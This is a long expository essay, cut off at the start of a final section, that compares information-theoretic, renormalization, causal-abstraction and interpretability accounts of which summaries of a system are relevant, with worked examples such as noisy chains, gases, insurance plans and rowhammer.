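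A free choice of ω also causes trouble. Suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in one model and that the two are independent in another. If we pair "set X₁ to 1" in the first model with "set both to 1" in the second, and do the same for 0, the results always match, although X₁ affects X₂ only in the first model. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. An intervention that fixes some of the detailed variables counts as setting certain simple variables only if, under τ, it fixes exactly those simple variables and leaves every combination of values possible for the rest.

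In one example, 99 people vote in three groups of 33, and the simple model keeps only the number of votes in favour in each group. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so it corresponds to an intervention in the simple model that sets that total. Fixing a single vote in favour only rules out a total of zero. It has no counterpart, because an intervention in the simple model must either set a total or leave it free.

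Beckers and Halpern call a simple model that satisfies these requirements an abstraction, provided that every simple state also has a detailed counterpart. In a strong abstraction, we can set any combination of the simple variables, and the match holds for every detailed intervention that has a counterpart. This is often too strict. For example, suppose we summarize an object's mass, velocity and height by its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone changes both energies. But at the new mass, suitable velocities and heights could still produce any pair of energies, so the rule for ω treats the change as if no one had intervened. The energies are an abstraction only if we exclude interventions on the mass alone.

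Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version. It is a strong abstraction that divides the detailed variables into separate groups and computes each variable in the simple model from one group. An extra group may hold detailed variables that the simple model ignores.

The separation matters because, when groups overlap, setting one simple variable can restrict another. Suppose two simple variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 × 100 image. Making the upper half entirely black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half, so the left-half count can't be set any lower. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) returns to this conjecture in a more general setting. If the conjecture holds, full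 freedom to intervene on the simple variables requires dividing the system into separate parts, as natural latents also do.

### How wrong a simple model may be

Simple models in science are rarely exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) illustrates this with El Niño, an unusual warming of the tropical Pacific. Earlier researchers had reduced wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid of locations to one wind variable and one temperature variable. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The two-variable model's predictions only approximated the outcomes in the detailed model.

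Beckers and colleagues measure the error by comparing the simple model's prediction with the summary of the detailed outcome, for each allowed intervention and each setting of the outside influences. If the largest gap is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction. Their "distance" between models is a distance between predictions, and the researcher chooses how to measure it.

Total cholesterol can be sound in this weaker sense. Suppose the allowed diets bring the total to 200 with LDL anywhere between 100 and 130. The risk then lies between 100 and 190, so a simple model that predicts 145 is off by at most 45.

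The worst case may be too strict. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to overheat one corner and leave the rest freezing, even if the room averages 70°F. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that uses the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a simple intervention. If 90% of the diets that reach a total of 200 split it 130/70 and the rest split it 100/100, a model that predicts a risk of 190 is wrong by 9 on average.

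Simplifying a detailed model before abstracting it, for example by treating gas molecules as frictionless balls, can turn a small error in the detailed model into a large one in the simple model. This can happen because the two levels may measure error on unrelated scales. If we instead start with an exact abstraction and then change the simple model's predictions by at most α, the final error is at most α.

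*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) defines an abstraction as any mapping that covers the whole simple model, and measures its quality with a separate score, the largest gap between the two routes. A score of zero means the models are consistent.

### Putting distance back

Wentworth's 2020 post pairs its predictive condition with a causal one, which does include distance. As before, f(X) is a summary of X, and X_far is everything outside the nearby set of X. Let S be any selection of the far variables, which someone may set to values s. The causal condition is

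P[X_far | do(f(X) = f\*), do(S = s)] = P[X_far | do(X = x\*), do(S = s)]

for every S, every s and every x\* whose summary is f\*. Setting f(X) to f\* means setting X to any value with that summary, so the condition requires all such values to have the same effect far away. A driver who plans to reach the highway by noon can work out the details later, provided that the details make no difference to the rest of the trip.

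The condition includes interventions on S because a planner wants to compare routes through Los Angeles without reconsidering the route out of San Francisco. These interventions make the condition stricter. Suppose a wire carries a bit X to a distant lamp, which lights only if X is 1 and a switch beside the lamp is on. If the switch is always off and nobody can touch it, X has no effect on anything far away, and its summary can be empty. If someone can turn the switch on, the summary has to keep X.

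Wentworth also proposes a combined condition, which requires the summary to support the same interventions on far variables whether someone sets X or observes it.

In the noisy chain, setting the first bit to 1 instead of 0 raises the chance of a 1 at link ten from 0.446 to 0.554. The causal condition, like the predictive one, therefore rules out dropping the noisy bit at any finite distance, and it needs the same kind of limit or tolerance. It is also narrower than abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense, because it concerns one variable's effects on distant variables and averages over everything nearby, whereas an abstraction has to be correct for all the simple variables at once.

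### Swapping states inside a neural network

Researchers can read and overwrite every number inside a neural network. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore propose causal abstraction as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for understandable algorithms inside AI models. Here the detailed model is the network, with a variable for each neuron, and the simple model is a proposed algorithm.

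An alignment map connects the algorithm to the neural network. It assigns a separate group of neurons to each of the algorithm's variables and gives a rule for translating the group's state into the variable's value. It ignores any remaining neurons. Geiger and colleagues show that every such map amounts to dropping some neurons, merging others into groups, and merging states of a group that stand for the same value.

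Researchers test an alignment map with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, and on another, the source. They then repeat the base run, but overwrite one group of neurons with the values those neurons had in the source run. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

A small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b, shows what the test can detect. One neuron computes a − b and another computes b − a, each giving 0 if the result is negative. A third computes a + b. The network outputs half the sum of the three, which equals the larger number. Geiger and colleagues merge the first two neurons into a single yes-or-no variable for whether a is at least as large as b. The resulting algorithm compares the numbers and returns the larger one.

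The network and this algorithm give the same output for every input, but they respond differently to a swap. Let the base be (1, 5) and the source (4, 1). In the source run, the first two neurons have the values 3 and 0, and the algorithm's variable is "yes". Copying these neuron values into the base run changes the network's output to (3 + 0 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The algorithm, with its variable set to "yes", returns a, which is 1.

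Geiger and colleagues present the algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network, but this holds only if nobody intervenes on the two merged neurons. A different algorithm, which computes the gap between the numbers and adds half of it to their average, passes the test. With a gap of 3 from the source and an average of 3 from the base, it also gives 4.5.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task with two pairs of shapes, in which the correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. They built a network by hand in which four neurons track whether the first pair matches and four others track whether the second does.

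Suppose the base is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, so the answer is False. The source is a square and a triangle followed by two triangles. Copying the first four neurons from the source run turns the first pair into a mismatch, so neither pair matches and the answer should become True. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each group of neurons. Taking the two groups from two different sources gives 531,441 combinations. The network matches the algorithm on all of them.

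### Concepts spread over many neurons

Trained networks often spread a concept over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other concepts. In another example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons store two bits in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron depends on both bits. Suppose both bits are 1, and we replace only the first neuron's value with its value from a run in which the bits are 0 and 1. The neurons then represent bits of about 0.12 and 0.68, which no input produces. The solution is to undo the rotation, swap in one bit from the other run and rotate back.

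This is not an intervention in the usual sense, because each neuron's new value depends partly on the value it would otherwise have had. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to such edits if they behave like ordinary interventions in two ways. Edits to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later edit to a variable must override an earlier one. Changing single digits of a number meets both requirements. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 5 and the units digit to 9 gives 459 in either order, although neither edit alone determines the whole number.

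When Geiger and others trained a network on the shapes task, its weights did not show whether it followed the algorithm. But a search over rotations found coordinates in which the algorithm was a constructive abstraction of the network. The restriction to rotations matters because almost any algorithm can fit a network if the alignment map is unrestricted.

Most real networks match an algorithm only partly, so Geiger and colleagues also define degrees of faithfulness. The simplest measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

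Accuracy is an average, unlike the worst-case error of Beckers and colleagues. A network that disagrees with the algorithm after one swap in a hundred has an accuracy of 99%, but its worst-case error is as large as if it disagreed every time. Accuracy also depends on how often the researchers draw each kind of swap. And swaps only test states that the network reaches on some input, so they don't show how it would behave in any other state.

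### Summaries that discard something relevant

Exact definitions break down when a summary groups together values with different effects, as total cholesterol does. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) use the term "abstract invariance condition" for the requirement that this never happens. Wentworth's causal condition is similar but covers only effects on far variables. Xia and Bareinboim note that people can rarely verify abstract invariance, and that it is likely to fail when data is compressed without considering causes. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) also warns that summaries that ignore causal structure can mislead.

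Xia and Bareinboim extend the theory to cases where the condition fails. In their example, two equally common insurance companies sell three plans:

| Plan | Price | Claims approved | Share of company 1's sales | Share of company 2's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | Cheap | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | Expensive | 90% | 50% | 50% |

An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive cannot tell how switching to a cheap plan would affect approval, because the two cheap plans have very different approval rates. Xia and Bareinboim interpret the switch as a random choice between those two plans. If the choice is made in proportion to each company's sales, a cheap plan from company 1 is plan 1 four times out of five, and the chance of approval is 74%. For company 2 the chance is 26%, and the average over both companies is 50%.

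This gives the simple model definite answers, but it also changes the causal structure. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the choice of plan. In the simple model, the company also influences approval directly. Even once we know that the plan is cheap, the company affects which cheap plan the customer has, a detail the simple model discards. The answers also depend on the sales figures. If company 1 began to sell mostly plan 2, the effect of its cheap plans would change even though each plan worked as before. A summary that satisfies the invariance condition does not have this weakness.

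### Learning the simple model from data

In most applications, an expert proposes a simple model and then tests it. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar observe that this is impossible for systems that nobody understands well enough to propose one, such as a network trained to solve protein folding. Many methods that learn abstractions from data need measurements of both the detailed and the simple variables, so someone must already know what the simple variables are. Saulus and colleagues use only measurements of the detailed variables.

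They assume that many detailed variables share the same causes and effects. Suppose three genes each influence the same four other genes. The causal graph has 12 arrows, but if the three genes act only through one hidden factor, 7 arrows are enough, three into the factor and four out of it. The factor contains everything about the first three genes that matters to the other four. It is therefore a summary much like the one in Wentworth's causal condition, with the four affected genes as the far variables.

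Saulus and colleagues prove that if all influences between the detailed variables pass through such factors, and each factor is computed from the detailed variables without added noise, then the factors form a uniform transformation of the system. Existing methods can learn such a graph from data, but several sets of factors may fit the same graph. Saulus and colleagues therefore add the anchor assumption. Roughly, each factor needs some detailed variables that influence only that factor, and some that are influenced only by that factor. The factors are then unique up to simple relabelling, even if the anchor variables aren't known in advance.

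The assumption allows a detailed variable to contribute to several factors, which an earlier method for linear systems by Zhu and others did not. It still excludes systems in which every variable that influences or responds to one factor also influences or responds to another. Saulus and colleagues tested their approach on simulated systems with known factors and on a neural network that does arithmetic. They had no known factors to compare with for the network, so they could judge the learned ones only qualitatively.

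## Where the accounts pick different summaries

The accounts use overlapping mathematics, and for a gas at equilibrium they select the same summary. But this agreement depends on special features of the gas, and the accounts select different summaries after simple changes to the question, so they don't seem to be the same idea in different notation.

### A gas at equilibrium

A sealed box of gas has a fixed volume and number of molecules. If we treat successive moments as the layers in the Telephone Theorem, information about the energy is preserved but details of individual molecules' motion are lost. If we instead treat well-separated chunks of the gas as the parts, the temperature is close to a natural latent. In a simple gas, the motion of a million molecules determines the temperature to within about 0.08%.

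Renormalization keeps the energy for a related reason. Collisions can pass energy from one patch of gas to the next but can't destroy it. A temperature difference spread over ten times the distance therefore takes about a hundred times as long to even out, while most other details vanish within a few collisions at any scale. For causal abstraction, *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* also uses the example of a gas, where someone who wants to change the pressure on the walls of a room can change the temperature and ignore the velocities of some 10²³ particles. With the volume and the number of molecules fixed, energy and temperature determine each other almost exactly, so the accounts all pick the same summary here.

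The redundancy claim depends on equilibrium. If the left half of the box starts hot and the right half cold, the total energy is still conserved, but no single chunk reveals it and the chunks have no common temperature. The causal claim also depends on equilibrium. Suppose someone rearranged the velocities so that every molecule bounced between the same two walls, with the total energy unchanged. The pressure on those walls would triple, and the pressure on the other four would drop to zero. Energy is therefore a sound causal variable only if the gas has time to settle after each allowed intervention.

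Local interactions matter because they make distant chunks of a system independent of each other once the temperature is known. Distant chunks of a star aren't independent even then, because gravity makes every part pull on every other.

The last factor is noise, without which information about the exact state of every molecule would survive. Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues (2023), in *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems*, show how the amount of noise affects the summary. They simulated a particle that jitters in a landscape with four wells, two on each side of a high barrier. With weak jitter, the particle stays in its well for a long time, so recording the well gives about two bits of information about its future. With strong jitter, it hops freely between the two wells on its side, so only the side is worth recording, which gives about one bit.

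### Evidence runs both ways

In the chain of noisy copies, setting the first bit to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability of a 1 at link ten by 0.107, but setting link ten does not change the first bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is 0.008 bits in both directions.

The other information-based accounts have the same symmetry. The reversed chain is also a chain of noisy copies with an error rate of 0.1, and the appendix to *The Telephone Theorem* treats the two directions as interchangeable. The Ising model, which has the same probabilities, has no arrows. The definition of a natural latent doesn't change if we swap the two parts.

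The disagreement is largest for information that never fades. Let X be link ten of the chain that carries an exact bit and a noisy one, and let the starting pair be the far variables. The smallest summary that satisfies Wentworth's predictive condition keeps both bits, which together carry 1.008 bits of information about the starting pair. The summary is empty under his causal condition, because no change to link ten affects the starting pair.

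This is a weak objection to the information-based accounts if the aim is to learn about the world. A geologist who reads the ancient climate from an ice core can't change that climate, and a theory that kept only influences would discard every record of the past. Observation alone also couldn't reveal which way the chain runs, since both directions produce the same data. The problem arises when someone treats a good predictor as a means of control. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* makes the same distinction, using information as the criterion for prediction and causal influence as the criterion for planning.

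### Two instruments with a common cause

Two things can also carry information about each other when neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999) gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but almost always together. The natural guess is that they share a source. Hans Reichenbach made the idea precise in 1956 by requiring, among other things, that the two events be independent once the cause is known. This independence requirement is the mediation condition for natural latents.

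Suppose that two distant seismometers each record whether the ground shook, that shaking has a 50% chance, and that each instrument is independently wrong 10% of the time. Their readings agree 82% of the time and share 0.320 bits of information. Links 0 and 2 of the noisy chain share the same amount, and the joint probabilities of all three variables also match, with the shaking in the place of link 1. An account that uses only these probabilities therefore can't distinguish a message passed along a line from a cause that two instruments share.

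Interventions distinguish the two cases. Setting link 0 to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability of a 1 at link 2 by 0.64, but forcing one seismometer to report a tremor has no effect on the other. If both instruments were perfectly accurate, the shaking would be an exact natural latent over the two readings, but neither reading would be causally relevant to the other.

An experiment in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* shows how a common cause can distort a summary. The simulated mice belong to one of two strains and may have any of four mutations. The first two mutations each add a little to body mass and together add much more. The third partly protects against that combination, and the fourth does nothing. The strain affects body mass directly and also affects how common the third and fourth mutations are.

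The task was to summarize the four mutations using only four values. When the aim was to keep as much control over body mass as possible, the method usually found a summary that ignored the fourth mutation and recorded the protective effect of the third. The ordinary information bottleneck, which aims at prediction, used the fourth mutation as a clue to the strain and did not record the protective effect.

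The bottleneck kept the clue because, under the model's equations, it provides 0.058 bits of information about body mass, while the protective effect provides only 0.055 bits. The second figure is low because only 9% of the mice have both of the first two mutations. In another experiment, which had no common cause, the predictive and causal methods found the same summary.

A breeder who only wants to predict the weight of a mouse is right to use the clue. The seismometer example is a stronger defence of natural latents. The readings share information about the earthquake, and people in both places need a word for earthquakes even though nobody can start or stop one. A causal model can include the earthquake as a variable only if someone has already thought of it, and the redundancy between the readings is a reason to look for it.

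### Rowhammer

A summary of a computer's memory can normally leave out physical details, but some of them matter under rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in neighbouring rows of memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, and they refresh each row at regular intervals before too much charge leaks away. Programs rely on memory isolation, which means that using one address should not alter the data at another. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed that rowhammer breaks this isolation on ordinary chips. *RowHammer* (2016) reports that they found flipped bits in 110 of 129 memory modules, including every module made in 2012 and 2013.

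The refresh normally makes the stored bit a good summary, because a cell that has lost a little charge gets it back and the loss has no later effect. But each row can withstand only a certain number of accesses to its neighbours between refreshes. *JENGA* (2026) describes this threshold and notes that shrinking the chips makes the disturbance worse. Beyond the threshold, some cells flip, and which ones flip depends on physical details that the stored bits don't record.

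Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one program in a million hammers the memory, and that a physical detail of the cells then decides one bit of the output. A summary that omits this detail loses at most a millionth of a bit on average, which is within almost any tolerance. But if an attacker runs the hammering program every time, the summary loses the whole bit each time.

The worst-case error that Beckers and colleagues use for approximate abstractions doesn't depend on how rare the program is. It exposes the failure if the allowed interventions include hammering, but it can be zero if they include only ordinary programs.

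Someone testing a simple model can also intervene on the variables it leaves out, such as the exact charges in a memory chip. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures of whether a simple explanation fits a detailed system. They used ten systems with agreed explanations and created broken versions of each explanation. Only causal measures reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when the test included interventions on the omitted variables.

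Such a test still has to include the cases that cause failures. Méloux and colleagues report that their measure can stabilize with as few as 30 sampled interventions. If one program in a million hammers the memory, a random sample of 30 programs has about a 0.003% chance of including one. Random sampling works well for ordinary failures, but finding an attack requires a deliberate search.

The averaging account can handle this case if we give it the attacker's distribution of programs instead of the ordinary one, because the predictive condition then retains the physical details that matter. But it can't provide one small summary that is adequate for both distributions, and a summary that is safe against every conceivable input might have to keep nearly everything. We therefore have to choose which inputs the summary should cover, as engineers do when they decide which attacks to defend against.

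Part of the puzzle also comes from confusing distance in software with distance on the chip. The hammered row and its victim may belong to different programs, but they are close neighbours on the chip, and the disturbance stays local. Even during an attack, the monitor depends on the memory only through the stored bits, including the flipped ones. But the present bits and the program no longer determine what the bits will be a moment later.

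### Summaries that predict their own future

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study this property. (Bernhard Geiger is one of the authors; the Geiger who wrote about neural networks is Atticus Geiger.) They consider a detailed state X that changes over time and a summary Z computed from it. The summary is informationally closed if

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

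Someone who has followed the summary then gains nothing about its future from the details.

Rosas and colleagues define a causal version of closure. They group detailed histories that lead to the same forecast for Z, and they group the histories of Z in the same way. Z is causally closed if the two groupings match. They prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure. They warn that closure guarantees anything about interventions only when X includes everything that matters, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden common causes.

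Computational closure is defined using the simplest machine that can produce a process, which has one internal state for each group of histories. Z is computationally closed if merging states in the machine for X gives the machine for Z. For a summary of the present state, informational closure implies computational closure, but a summary can be computationally closed without being informationally closed.

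The counterexample has four equally common states. States 1 and 3 lead to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. The summary is A in states 1 and 2 and B in states 3 and 4. The sequence of letters looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so past letters don't help predict the next one, but the current detailed state determines it completely. The summary is computationally closed only in a trivial way, because a machine for coin tosses needs only one state, and merging all the states of any machine produces a one-state machine.

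If a thousand screens all show the current letter, that letter is an exact natural latent over them, because anyone can read it from any one screen and the screens are independent once it is known. But knowing the letter doesn't help predict what the screens will show next.

Conversely, a summary can be closed over time without being redundant anywhere. Rosas and colleagues discuss a ring of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, every cell becomes 1 if the sum of itself and its two neighbours is odd, and 0 if it is even. In a ring of five cells, for example, a lone 1 becomes three 1s. Whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes, so this parity predicts its own future perfectly. But if every starting pattern is equally likely, seeing all the cells except one reveals nothing about the parity.

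A defender of natural latents can answer both cases. People are unlikely to form a concept of something that no local observer can detect, so leaving out the parity may be an advantage. And if the aim is prediction, we can treat different moments as the parts, instead of different screens. The letter then stops being a natural latent, because successive letters share no information.

Closure also doesn't determine how long a summary stays informative. In the chain with two bits per link, the exact bit and the noisy bit are each closed, because knowing the other bit never improves the forecast. A more physical example is a diffusion model from Rosas and colleagues, in which each step picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other of two chambers with probability q. The number of molecules in the left chamber is closed, since it doesn't matter which molecules they are. But the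 gap between the expected count and n/2 is multiplied by 1 − 2q/n at every step. With 40 molecules and q = 0.5, only 0.6% of an initial imbalance remains, on average, after 200 steps. The Telephone Theorem's summary discards the count in the limit, although the count is the right variable for predicting or controlling the next few steps.

Physicists often expect slow variables to be closed. The density and temperature of a patch of fluid change slowly because matter and energy have to flow through its edges. By the time the density and temperature have changed, the fast molecular motions have settled into a pattern that depends only on the slow variables, so the details of those motions no longer help predict how the slow variables will change.

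Schmitt and colleagues used the information bottleneck to compress a system's present state into a summary that predicts its state a time Δt later. They proved that when keeping any information first becomes worthwhile, the best summary depends on the state only through its slowest-fading feature. This resembles the result Gordon and colleagues obtained for renormalization, with a time delay in place of a spatial buffer. They assume that the system has no memory beyond its present state, has reached a steady state, and has a clear gap between its slow and fast features.

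Slowness alone doesn't always identify the summary we want. In the diffusion model, information about which chamber a particular molecule occupies fades by the same factor per step as the imbalance in the count. We therefore have reason to choose the count over the molecule's position only when our question is about the count.

A slow, predictive summary may also fail to be closed. Schmitt and colleagues recorded only which of two wells, left or right, a jittering particle was in. A particle that has just arrived on the right is probably near the barrier and may soon go back, whereas one that has been there longer is probably deep in the well. The previous reading therefore improves the forecast, and the exact position improves it further. Recording four regions instead of two strengthened the dependence on earlier readings, because the particle was more often near a boundary. So the best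 summary of a given size for predicting the detailed system can still be a poor basis for a model that runs on the summary alone.

The accounts also differ in what someone has to supply before applying them:

| Account | What counts as far | What counts as relevant | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone Theorem | Many layers from the source | Information about the source that every layer passes on | The source and the layers |
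| Natural latents | Another part of the system, at any distance | Information that each part contains and that explains the dependence between parts | The parts, their probabilities and a tolerance |
| Renormalization | A larger length scale | Quantities whose influence grows with scale | A scale and a rule for coarse-graining |
| Causal abstraction | No distance required | Differences that change the results of allowed interventions | The grouping of variables and the interventions |
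| Closure over time | Later moments | Details that improve forecasts of the summary | A candidate summary and the detailed process |

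## Who chooses the parts, the scale and the observer

Every account of relevance compared so far needs its user to supply something, such as the parts, a tolerance or a coarse-graining rule. Wentworth nevertheless thinks information at a distance is a property more of the universe than of whoever describes it. He compares it to the conservation of energy, which people write as equations but which also holds in places nobody has seen. If he is right, different reasonable choices should lead to much the same summaries.

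### Two particles, two descriptions

*Natural Abstractions* tests the choice of parts with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position reveals which side both are on, so the positions carry redundant information. But a physicist could just as well describe the particles by their centre of mass and their separation, and those two numbers may share no information.

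For example, suppose a fair coin decides which side of zero the two particles are on, and their centre of mass is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2 metres from zero. The first particle is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 metre of the centre, and the second is equally far from the centre in the opposite direction. The two positions then share 1.72 bits, one of which is the side. The centre of mass and the separation share no information, because they are independent. Each pair of quantities can be computed from the other, but a search for redundant information finds the side in the two positions and nothing in the centre of mass and separation.

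Copying variables, another of the critique's examples, can have an even larger effect. Ten independent coin tosses contain no redundant information. If each result appears twice in the list of variables, redrawing one variable at a time preserves all 10 bits, because the remaining copy always determines the redrawn one. Whether a natural latent exists depends on how the variables are grouped into parts. If the twenty variables are separate parts, there is none, since a mediator must contain all ten results and no single variable determines them all. If the ten originals form one part and the ten copies another, all 10 bits are an exact natural latent.

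Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world, into patches of space and time. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five far-apart patches, and that an agent's senses would not normally deliver such mixtures. Any reversible rewriting of the state within a patch leaves the information it shares with other patches unchanged, but redefining several variables together can remove the duplicate copies of that information.

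One of the critique's co-authors was not convinced, because physicists do describe large clouds of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and these variables mix the positions of all the particles. Many small rewritings, each mixing only neighbouring variables, can also add up to one that mixes distant variables if the neighbourhoods overlap.

In Wentworth's answer, locality fixes the parts only after someone has decided how large a patch is. If the two particles are far apart and an observer stands beside each, the positions are the right variables. But an astronomer with a small telescope sees a double star as a single patch of sky, and within that patch the centre of mass and the separation describe the stars as well as their two positions do.

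### The noisy chain as a row of kinks

The chain of noisy copies can also be described by its first bit and its kinks, the places where two neighbouring links differ. Together these determine the whole chain. Errors occur independently at each copying step with probability 0.1, so the kinks do too. Neighbouring kinks therefore share no information, even though neighbouring links share 0.531 bits.

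Renormalization gives different results for the two descriptions. Removing every second link squares the correlation between neighbours, and after enough rounds the links look like independent coin tosses. Removing every second kink leaves the remaining kinks independent, and they still occur with probability 0.1 after any number of rounds. When copying is nearly perfect, the error rate is therefore relevant under the first procedure and marginal under the second.

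Removing kinks is a local operation on kinks. Translating the result back into links means rebuilding each new link from the first bit and all the surviving kinks before it, and each new link then depends on every original link up to that point. The coarse-graining is therefore local when described in kinks but nonlocal when described in links.

Physicists call this kind of translation Kramers–Wannier duality. In the two-dimensional Ising model, it exchanges strong and weak coupling, so an ordered state of one set of spins is a disordered state of the other. *Dualities of Fields and Strings* (2014) notes that each dual variable flips a whole half-line of the original spins. In the quantum spin chain, according to *Entanglement content of kink excitations* (2024), the interactions are local in both the spin and the kink description, but a region of the chain has no well-defined counterpart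 among the kinks. Local interactions are therefore not enough to determine which variables are the parts.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, a proposal to apply renormalization to neural networks, mention a similar case at the critical point of the Ising model. Physicists can rewrite the model's spins as fermions, a type of quantum particle. Blurring the fermion description slightly is a natural, local way to coarse-grain it, but the same operation is inherently nonlocal in terms of spins. (The rewriting itself is the Jordan–Wigner transformation, which is distinct from the duality. *Entanglement asymmetry and quantum Mpemba effect for Kramers-Wannier duality* (2026) uses it to express the duality in terms of fermions.)

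Even the measured loss of information can depend on the choice of variables. *Misanthropic Entropy and Renormalization as a Communication Channel* (2021) treats renormalization of the two-dimensional Ising model as a noisy channel from fine details to coarse ones. The model has a duality that pairs high temperatures with low ones, but the paper's entropy measure behaves differently on the two sides of the critical point. The paper attributes this to the energy function being written in local spins, which favours one of the two descriptions. The paper leaves finding a measure that respects the duality for future work.

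Greenspan and colleagues describe this choice as "quite forgiving in practice". The translation preserves the consistency of the renormalization and its large-scale result, and in physics many different notions of scale lead to the same coarse theory.

The row of kinks shows that this tolerance for different choices has a limit. A physicist would reject removing every second kink because the rebuilt chain has the wrong correlations. Neighbouring links in the rebuilt chain have a correlation of 0.8, but links two steps apart in the original chain have a correlation of 0.64. This objection assumes that a coarse description should preserve the correlations between links, so someone must first decide which quantities to preserve.

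For the chain, Wentworth's appeal to locality can justify that decision. An instrument placed at links 10 to 20 can read those links, and anyone who has read them can work out the kinks in between. Nobody can work out the links from those kinks alone, because flipping all eleven bits leaves every kink unchanged. A list of kinks therefore omits something that a local instrument could measure. This argument favours the links, but it relies on a fact about instruments that is not in the equations for the interactions.

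### A gear in another galaxy

*Natural Abstractions* argues that most interesting concepts are relevant only at finite distances. Its example is a gear, whose rotation speed matters to someone across the room but not to someone in another galaxy, because noise has wiped out any trace of it by then. By the heat death of the universe, the gear's rotation will be irrelevant everywhere. A theorem about infinite distance, such as the Telephone Theorem, may therefore leave out the concepts we want.

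To illustrate the problem, suppose each link in the chain carries the usual noisy bit and a second, reliable bit that flips with probability one in a million at each step. Both bits are fair and independent at the start.

| Copying steps | Information about the starting pair (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.531 |
| 10 | 1.008 |
| 100 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.920 |
| 100,000 | 0.561 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 |

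In the infinite limit, both bits disappear and the summary is empty. But between 10 and 10,000 steps, the chain loses only 0.09 bits. An observer in that range should keep the reliable bit and drop the noisy one, and the exact distance hardly matters. A proposed repair for the theory is to look for such plateaus, ranges of distance over which the retained information stays nearly constant.

Wentworth has also sketched an argument for plateaus that doesn't use distance. Take n variables that carry information about a target Y, and remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The losses cannot add up to more than H(Y), so at least one step loses no more than H(Y)/n. Removing any other variable at that step would have lost no more than that. The information about Y present just before that step is therefore nearly redundant, in that removing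 any single variable loses at most H(Y)/n of it.

With a one-bit target and 10,000 variables, some step must lose at most 0.0001 bits. The hypothesis is that good concepts are found at these low-loss steps, or plateaus. But the argument allows a plateau at the very end, when no information about the target is left to lose.

A plateau may also be too short to mean anything. Suppose the target is ten coin tosses and the variables are two copies of each result. Removing the first copy of a result loses no information and removing the second loses one bit, so the information falls in ten one-bit steps. We can exclude these short plateaus by requiring a long one, which the same counting argument also provides. If we divide 10,000 removals into 100 runs of 100, at least one run must lose no more than 0.01 bits of information about a one-bit target. But someone has to choose the length, the tolerance,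 the target and, as *Natural Abstractions* points out, the variables.

Some systems have no useful plateau along their length. For example, a chain might carry twenty bits, where the first flips with probability 0.1 per step and each of the others flips half as often as the one before. Over most of the range, every doubling of the distance destroys about one more bit, so no distance is a natural boundary between levels. The critique raises the question of whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or levels that blend smoothly into one another. The theorems are consistent with both, so only observation of actual systems can answer it.

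A critic of the claim that all minds share the same concepts argues that concepts learned at one scale may not carry over smoothly to another. The critic's example is caustics, the bright curves that form where light focuses, like those on the floor of a swimming pool. The theory of light rays predicts infinite brightness on these curves. The wave theory predicts finite brightness and a pattern of fine fringes, but the overall shape follows the rays. If the wavelength is zero, the fringes vanish, and if it is too long, the shape blurs. The concept of a caustic therefore belongs to an intermediate range of wavelengths, and physicists need both theories to explain it.

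This is a good argument against a single list of concepts for every scale. It is much weaker against plateaus, because any observer who studies light within the intermediate range will find the same caustics. Greenspan and colleagues likewise define relevance relative to the scale at which we observe a system or intervene on it. In a neural network, they would stop coarse-graining at the scale of the behaviour that researchers want to measure, since doing so indefinitely would leave only meaningless noise. Researchers then set the scale by choosing what to ask, but the system determines which details are relevant at that scale.

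### Information that nobody can use

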